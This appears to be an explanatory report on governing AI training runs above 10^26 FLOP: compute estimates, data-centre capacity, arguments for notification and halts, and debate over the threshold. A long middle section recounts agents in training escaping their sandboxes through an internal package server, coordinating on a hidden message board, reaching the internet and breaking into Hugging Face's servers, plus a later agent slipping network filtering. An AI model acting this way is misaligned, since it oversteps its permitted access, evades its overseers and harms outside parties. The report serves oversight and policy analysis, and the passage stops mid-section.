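# Monitoring AI training runs above 10^26 FLOP: reasons, reporting and verification

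## What a training run of 10^26 FLOP involves

A training run is the computation that sets the weights of an AI model, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Governments treat the size of that computation as a rough sign of how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, the finished model will be. Several laws place duties on developers whose runs exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations. Monitoring such runs means learning of them while a developer is planning them or carrying them out, and checking that the developer's account is true and complete. How feasible that is depends first on how many chips a run uses, how long it lasts, and how much electricity it takes.

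### Operations and speed

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Chip makers write FLOPS, with a capital S, for the speed, but some policy writers use FLOPs for the total, so similar-looking figures in a datasheet and a statute can measure different things. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines training compute as the computational resources that go into training a model, measured in FLOP. The 10^26 threshold applies to this total, not to the speed of computation.

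### What the chips do at each stage

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model receives a vast quantity of text, and often images, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of data, software adjusts every weight so that the predictions would have been slightly better.

No single chip has enough memory to train a large model. NVIDIA's H100, the AI chip used as the reference in most published calculations, has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 H100s, and training adds working data. Developers therefore spread each copy of the model over many chips and run many copies at once on different parts of the data. After each step, the copies must combine their corrections to the weights before continuing.

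The interconnect, the fast links between chips and between servers, carries that traffic. A cluster is a group of chips whose links are good enough for all of them to work on one task. NVIDIA lists the H100's chip-to-chip link speed as 900 gigabytes per second. Its newer GB300 NVL72 system connects 72 chips in one rack at a combined 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip. The network that leaves the rack gives each chip only 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second. If the links are too slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle at every step. This is the main reason developers have preferred to pre-train in one place, though methods for training across several sites exist.

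Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication between them. Only updating the weights requires the close communication between chips that pre-training does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, although more computation in the initial training still helps. For the purpose of a compute threshold, a training run lasts from the first step of pre-training to the last step of reinforcement learning.

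Inference is running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. A group of chips holds one copy of the model and answers many users at once, and different copies don't need to communicate with each other. Inference takes up a great deal of hardware, partly because developers now let models use more computation on each answer. The same chips can do both training and inference. A building full of H100s could be serving a chatbot one week and training its successor the next, and it would look the same from outside. Erben and colleagues add that newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, which makes the two harder to tell apart even with measurements from inside the building.

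### The standard example

The total for a run follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Forty per cent is a common assumption for a well-organised run. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, uses it too, and cites a Google figure of about 46% for the company's PaLM model. (Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic.)

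NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Training generally does not use sparsity, so the right figure is half of that, or about 10^15 FLOP per second. Clark points out that the datasheet does not contain enough information to work this out, and an official who used the listed figure in the formula would be wrong by a factor of two.

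The sum then runs as follows.

1. One H100 does 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days.
4. A developer who wants the model in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips.

A single H100 would take about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips needed for the 100-day run depends on utilisation: about 39,000 at 30% and about 23,000 at 50%. Calculating with 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's maximum speed, which halves the number of chips if utilisation stays the same. Erben and colleagues call this method the hardware-based approach; the alternative starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

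The standard run draws roughly 50 to 65 megawatts (MW) of electricity, about as much as a small city, for more than three months. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them draw about 20 MW, and the processors, memory, fans and network equipment around them roughly double this. Globaia, which republishes data from the research group Epoch AI, lists an xAI site in Atlanta with the computing capacity of 11,470 H100s and a power figure of 17.3 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts for each. At that ratio, the standard run's computing equipment needs a little over 40 MW and uses roughly 100 gigawatt-hours over the whole run. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power needed.

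Clark assumed that renting chips cost $2 per chip-hour in 2024, with a bulk discount. At that price, a run using 16-bit numbers, which takes about 69 million chip-hours, costs about $139 million. Clark's own total is half that, $69 million, because the calculation uses 8-bit numbers. Clark then multiplies by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gives $104 million. The same allowance raises the 16-bit figure to about $208 million. All these figures change in proportion to rental prices, and none covers staff, data or the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

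### The same run on newer chips

The H100 is no longer the chip that developers install in their largest sites. NVIDIA's newer GB300 reaches 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity, according to Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on AI hardware. NVIDIA's own figure for a full rack gives the same result when divided by 72 chips and halved to exclude sparsity. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.16 million chip-days, or 11,600 chips in 161 racks for 100 days. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, gives 220 MW for 110,000 GB300 processors, or 2 kilowatts each, so the servers for this run would draw about 23 MW. That is a little over half the power of the H100 cluster, which would make the run harder for the authority to detect from its electricity use.

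On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that a still newer system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped to customers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduces NVIDIA's specifications, which give each chip 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits. At those speeds, the 100-day run would need about 7,200 chips (100 racks) at 16 bits or about 1,650 chips (23 racks) at 8 bits. The 8-bit estimate is probably too low for a real run, since some parts of training need more precise numbers and faster chips are harder to keep busy. Even so, the space needed for the equipment behind a 10^26 FLOP run is shrinking from a large hall towards a small part of one.

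### The largest site now operating

Developers have mostly used the gain in speed to build bigger. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites from satellite images, permits, company disclosures and visible cooling equipment. It gives capacity both in H100-equivalents and as IT power, which is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

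In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 MW, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave that figure on 6 November. By the end of November, the estimates in its database were 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

At 40% utilisation, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents perform about 5.9 × 10^20 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 47 hours. The 1,112,000 H100-equivalents that went with the older figure of 946 MW would take 2.6 days. In mid-2024 the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed 29 days. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the shortest possible duration of a 10^26 run has halved at the same pace.

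Two days is the minimum, and a developer would have trouble reaching it. Each step of training must end before the next begins, so beyond some number of chips, adding more speeds up training very little, and reinforcement learning on long tasks has to wait for the tasks to finish. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor also share Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. But a tenth of the site would be enough to finish in 20 days, and a 100-day run would take up only 2% of it. An authority that hopes to notice a run while it is going on may therefore have days or weeks instead of the months it once had, or may have to detect a run that uses only a small part of a very busy site. Construction gives more warning, since land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025 and the first chips were running in October, but a new run in a finished building needs no such preparation.

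### Who can train at this scale

Many large technology companies now have the hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run. The table applies the same formula to eight sites, using Epoch AI's capacity figures and assuming that each site achieves 40% utilisation and is used entirely for one run. These assumptions may be too generous for some sites.

| Site | Owner of the chips or site | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
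|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 3.8 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | 310,000 | 9.3 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | 130,000 | 22 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 36 |

A data center's owner is often not the developer using it. OpenAI uses Abilene and shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, and Anthropic uses New Carlisle. Google has no site among the five largest but runs many medium-sized ones. The Chinese sites are small by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November. Horinger could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so the difference in size hardly matters for a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data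 centers updates* lists another operating site in the region, Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, with 48,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in two months.

A developer also does not have to own a site or be its main user. Specialised cloud companies rent out capacity on a scale that would have led the world two years earlier. CoreWeave's campus in Denton, Texas, for example, reached an estimated 250,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. A customer with a few hundred million dollars could in principle rent enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The number of developers probably stays small less because of the hardware than because few organisations have the data, a reason to spend the money, and engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together.

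A company can also have enough chips for a run of this size without having done one. Built for AI's *Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's model data, lists estimates of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 3 × 10^26 for Grok 3.

### Why the totals are seldom public

Developers rarely publish details of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among companies making reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its computation. They had to base much of their guidance to European officials on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

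Companies probably withhold these figures for commercial reasons. Competitors could use the total to estimate roughly how much a company spent, and compare it with the model's performance to judge how efficient the company's methods are. A breakdown by stage would show how much of its compute the company devotes to reinforcement learning. There may also be a legal reason, since a company that publishes a figure above a legal threshold has admitted that the duties apply to it.

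Outside analysts use the same formula as the standard example, but every term is uncertain. Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.4 either way, and puts utilisation between 30 and 50% and the length of the run between 60 and 120 days. The highest estimate is then more than six times the lowest. This is precise enough to identify a run of 10^27 FLOP as above the threshold, but not to determine whether a run near 10^26 exceeded it.

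## Why governments would watch training runs, and the objections

Until late 2023, the United States government usually learned of a powerful new AI model at the same time as the public. That October, an executive order by President Biden required developers to notify the government of any planned or ongoing training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discussed the order a few months later, when no publicly known model had reached that figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The arguments for giving governments such notice don't depend on the order, though some are much better than others.

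### Chips are easier to watch than people or code

Training a leading model takes hardware, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is the easiest of these for a government to oversee, because it is hard to hide, easy to count, possible to withhold, and made by few companies. When they wrote, a large AI cluster had tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts, and filled a building the size of several football fields. Its owner needed permits and a power supply before opening it. Chips have measurable speeds and memory, so an official can add up their capacity. Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, most simply by unplugging them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few other companies dominate chip design and the supply of chip-making machines.

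Algorithms and people are much harder to track than computing power. Algorithms are easy to copy, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. A research team's talent is even harder to measure, and privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can go in trying.

All this is a good argument for tracking chips, but a weaker one for thinking that an authority could see a training run. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, so for now an authority that wants to know about runs mostly has to ask the developers. Most of the computing is inference; Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 90% from Amazon's cloud business and 80 to 90% from NVIDIA. They also acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer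 hidden this way. Sites have also grown since 2024, when their example of an AI supercomputer was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would now take up only a small fraction of Colossus 2.

### An estimate before the model exists

A developer can calculate a training run's total compute from its plans before the run starts. Nobody can test the model at that point, so training compute is one of the few relevant numbers that an authority could have.

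Training compute gives some indication of what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows. But Sastry and colleagues note that these laws are much less reliable at predicting how well a model will do a particular task, where improvements can be sudden, and they call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability. How good a proxy it is matters mainly for deciding where to set the threshold. An authority can use a run's planned compute to identify the few projects that deserve attention, but not to predict what it will find when it examines them.

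Developers can test a model's capabilities before training ends, because they save copies of the weights along the way, though supporters of monitoring sometimes claim that testing has to wait. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by a group that evaluates AI models, finds policies that schedule tests during training as well as before and after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its own rules require the strictest safeguards. Early tests make it more useful to notify an authority of a run, because the authority can then ask for results before the run ends.

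### Harm before release

Many product rules take effect when a company puts a product on the market, but an AI model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. The clearest case so far came from OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer to complete tasks, and each agent had its own isolated virtual machine. Many had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network, and some used it to get around these restrictions. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached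 the internet by making the server send a request on its behalf. A month later, agents had administrator access to the server.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. The security team rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the agents' message board, and cybersecurity testing resumed.

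One of the tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet, where they began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one of them found and shared 14 publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Over the next two days, the agents used previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to several of its clusters. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

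Duties that begin at release would never have applied to the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had built it for internal use only. It also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its products. In a later experiment, running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than it would be after release.

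It is less clear that notice of the run would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says only that the model's scale is comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, so outsiders can't tell whether its training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The intrusion happened during testing, although the behaviour behind it first appeared in training. Some people at OpenAI already knew far more than a notification would have told a government. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. An entry in a government register would probably have changed nothing, but an inspector who asked which tests were running without monitoring might have made a difference, since OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In *Out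 of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both the developers' security and the government's oversight of AI.

Theft is another reason to monitor training runs before a model is released. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of a run that may have cost more than $100 million. In July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached stored cloud credentials. The agents were looking for test answers, but a hostile intruder with the same access could have looked for model weights.

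A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next model. OpenAI's staff already use coding agents internally. If an unreleased model makes this research much faster, its developer could pull well ahead before outsiders know the model exists. The July incident is direct evidence of harm before release, but the concern about faster research depends on the size of the speed-up, which outsiders have trouble measuring.

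Developers have largely accepted that risk begins before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to METR, companies' policies commonly include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. However, companies check their own compliance with these policies, and a government that hasn't been notified of a run wouldn't know to ask about it.

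### Stopping a run

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which provides some evidence on whether a developer can halt a run that is under way. In the first pause, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

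The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI had told staff in August to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

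OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and said it would not resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Stopping a run is therefore technically possible, although the first attempt was slow. The developer can restart from the last saved copy of the weights without wasting the work already done. The main loss is time. In the standard example of 29,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour, a halt leaves about $1.4 million of chip time unused each day, or $15 million over 11 days, unless the developer finds other work for the chips. Delay probably matters more to a company in a close race. OpenAI says its safety work after July caused significant cost and delays to its research.

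In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave control of the switch to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models. Stan, drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes that experts doubt a switch would be enough because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the company may not control. This matters more for a model already serving the public than for one in training, which runs on a known set of chips and has no customers depending on it.

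### What notice would let an authority do

An authority that knows about a run could prepare tests, check security, ask the developer to justify going ahead, or order a halt if the law allows it. How useful each step is depends on whether the authority learns of the run before it starts or during it.

| Step | Notice of a planned run | Notice of an ongoing run |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare tests | Time to design tests and find testers | Partly trained versions to test, but less time to prepare |
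| Check security | Weaknesses can be fixed before there is a model to steal or contain | Inspectors see the controls in actual use |
| Ask for a safety case | Evidence comes from plans and smaller models | Evidence can come from the model itself |
| Order a halt | The run starts late | Chips stand idle, and the unfinished model needs guarding |
| Know the facts | Forecasts, which may change | Real dates, chip numbers and totals |

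Advance notice matters more as runs get shorter. A government team that learned of a 20-day run on the day it began would struggle to design new hacking or biology tests, arrange access to the model and get results before the run ended. With three months' notice, the team could have the tests ready. It could also ask for results from smaller models first. OpenAI chose to collect such results when it held back its largest run in August.

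The justification could take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee. The end of pre-training looks like a good time for such a review, because there is a model to test by then and the stage in which OpenAI's agents began getting round their restrictions has not started.

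The July incident suggests specific security questions: which servers the agents can reach, whether monitoring covers tests as well as training, who can stop the run, and whether anyone has tried stopping it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors, so a company in a hurry has a reason to leave gaps. A drill before the run might have exposed the fault in the automatic stop that failed in September.

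Developers change the length of training runs, add stages and discover new capabilities partway through, as OpenAI did with Astra. A notice sent before the start and never updated would soon be out of date, so an authority would want both an early notice and reports during the run.

Monitoring could also help competing developers hold back together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes an OpenAI proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. The proposal leaves the exact limits open. OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. Under any such agreement, each company would need a way to know that the others were complying, and reports to a common authority are an obvious option.

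### Secrets and spies

From a report on a planned run, a competitor could learn how much a company is spending and when to expect its next model, and a foreign intelligence service could learn where to look for the weights. Sastry and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to governing AI through compute, warn that information developers disclose to regulators could become a prime target for espionage. They add that much would depend on how carefully the regulator protected it.

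An authority can reduce the danger by asking for less. It needs the approximate total compute, the dates and a person to contact, but not the training method or the weights. Epoch AI already publishes the locations of the largest sites. But a list showing which site will hold a valuable new model, and in which month, would give a spy new information, and detailed findings about weak security would be worse. The objection is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material at the developer's premises and let inspectors read it there, though this slows their work.

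### Smaller firms and the power of the state

Critics have also warned that licensing the use of large amounts of compute could keep out new competitors, centralise power, and let established companies shape the rules in their own favour. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard for these objections. The objections are strong against requiring companies to get permission to train, but weaker against a duty to report, because filing a report costs very little compared with renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

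That reply could weaken with time. Faster chips make a run of a given size cheaper, so a threshold that now affects only very well-funded companies could later cover much smaller ones unless governments raise it. Governments may also require more of the companies they cover. A safety case and round-the-clock monitoring cost much more than a notification, and large companies can spread that cost over more products.

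The effect on privacy depends on who does the reporting. A developer that declares its own run discloses nothing about anyone else. Searching for undeclared runs is more intrusive because data centre owners would have to monitor what their customers compute and report it, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. A government with the power to halt runs could also use it to pressure a company it disliked. Requiring written grounds for a halt and allowing a quick appeal to a court would limit this abuse, though halts would take somewhat longer.

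### Runs moving abroad

If one country's rules become burdensome, developers may train somewhere else. Sastry and colleagues cite critics who raise a related objection, that barriers to trade in computing and AI could slow a promising industry. They also report concerns that American limits on chip exports will push China to build its own supply faster.

A company can't move a large data centre quickly, but it can rent chips in another country. The simplest answer is to attach the duty to the company, so that an American developer has to report a run wherever it takes place. This would not cover foreign developers. Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, is big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and an American law would not make Huawei report one. A government needs an international agreement or its own means of detection to learn of such runs. A simple duty to report probably gives companies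 little incentive to move, because reporting costs far less than relocating. The incentive would be much greater if the authority could delay a run for months.

### Knowledge without power to act

The hardest objection is that a government might receive the reports and then do nothing. Events in the summer of 2026 give this objection some support. OpenAI's staff had the alert of 27 June and full authority to stop the evaluation, but they let it continue. A government official with less information and no legal power to intervene would be unlikely to do better.

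An authority that is told about a training run can prepare tests, send a security team if the developer agrees, or warn other companies, all without the power to halt the run. But to give a warning, it needs to hear about incidents during the run as well as about the run itself. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and a report then could have given other companies time to prepare.

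## Whether 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold

A government that wants notice of large training runs has to define "large". Most American proposals have copied the figure of 10^26 FLOP from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order does not explain the number, but the most likely reason for it is that no known model had used that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. A reporting requirement set there would cover the next generation of models and place no burden on anyone in the meantime.

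The drafters meant the figure to be provisional. It was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the department had not done when President Trump revoked the order. California still adopted the figure to define a "frontier model" in SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often set a high training threshold, whereas the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 FLOP.

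### What scaling laws do and don't support

The case for using compute at all comes from scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the link between compute and loss, a model's average error in predicting text, as a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In its simplest form:

loss = a × compute^(−b)

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Each further factor of ten reduces the loss by the same proportion, so it's natural to write thresholds as powers of ten.

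The formula gives a smooth curve, with no jump at 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, models trained with more compute than that would probably have been better than any that people had tested, in ways nobody could list beforehand, which was a good reason to examine them closely. That reason gets weaker with every model that crosses the threshold, and it never implied that models below the threshold were safe. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently believed that the same amount of compute could carry different risks in different fields.

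### How many models are above the line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The number above 10^26 is smaller and much less certain because it depends on outside estimates, such as those for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Kumar and Manning of the research group GovAI, forecasts that by the end of 2028 a total of 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the one before.

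An authority that only has to read notifications could cope with any of these numbers, since even 306 models over several years is no more than one or two a week. An authority that wanted to test each model thoroughly would struggle with far fewer. The right threshold therefore depends partly on the duties it triggers, and it can be low if those duties take little work.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

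Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations in AI Regulation*. They argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that it has practical advantages other measures lack: developers can quantify it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify the figure. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They argue that an authority should use it to select which models must be reported and examined, then use the examination to decide which safeguards each model needs.

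Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. In one of Hooker's examples, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-weight model released a year earlier, in 2023. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each fragment of text in the training data, puts Falcon's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model's at about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Developers can also improve a finished model with a little further training, or by letting it compute for longer on each answer, and neither adds much to the training total.

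The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both treat compute as imprecise, and Heim and Koessler would not use it to measure danger. They differ on how much imprecision a first filter can tolerate, and the two kinds of error have very unequal consequences. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer files a form and the model may be tested, but if a dangerous model stays below, nobody examines it at all, because only models above the threshold are examined. Compute therefore works as a first filter only while nearly all dangerous models are above the threshold. Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against a fixed threshold chosen in 2023, but a weak one against measuring compute at all.

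California's own advisers agreed with Heim and Koessler. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts, preceded SB 53. According to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report accepted compute as an "initial filter" for finding companies that may deserve more scrutiny, but said that a definition based on compute alone ignored how people actually use the models. Governor Newsom had sounded closer to Hooker a year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at such a law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, which warned that a focus on only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". Newsom later signed SB 53, which relies on the same 10^26 threshold.

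### Frontier models below the line

For two years, the question of how many dangerous models might fall below 10^26 FLOP was mostly theoretical. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took far less, and the models below the threshold included ones that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

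The figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving that out can't explain it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the total also covers training after pre-training.

McCandlish did not list the models or give their totals, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, guesses that the models below the threshold are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models took more compute. The claim reflects well on Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November, because it makes the company's researchers look efficient. But McCandlish used the claim to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the claim easier to believe.

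Data on pretraining loss fit the same account. OpenAI published its loss record in November, and Anthropic published its own in December. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. More chips can't plausibly explain that. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and had produced all of the earlier decline, then under the formula above it would have to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000 times, in a year to make loss fall seven times faster. Most of the gain must have come from better methods and data, although OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and other kinds of text may show a smaller change.

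Older estimates of algorithmic progress already implied that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was becoming less meaningful. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Thirty-seven months passed between the executive order and McCandlish's announcement. At one halving every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would now need about 4 × 10^24. It would need 1.6 × 10^25 if compute halved every 14 months, and 6 × 10^23 if it halved every five. The eight-month and five-month estimates are below even the 10^25 that Anthropic now proposes.

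The very largest models are still above the threshold, since developers have mostly used their compute savings to make models better. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But models one step behind the largest could fall below the threshold. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov supposes, and methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, another developer using those methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP.

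SB 53 reduces the effect somewhat, because it regulates companies as well as models. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP remains a "frontier developer" even if its next model uses less compute. But the duties that apply to a particular frontier model don't apply to a model trained below the threshold, even if that model is more capable.

### What the line had to do with the Hugging Face break-in

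IT之家 also reports that McCandlish believes reliance on the compute threshold kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. California officials gave a different explanation.

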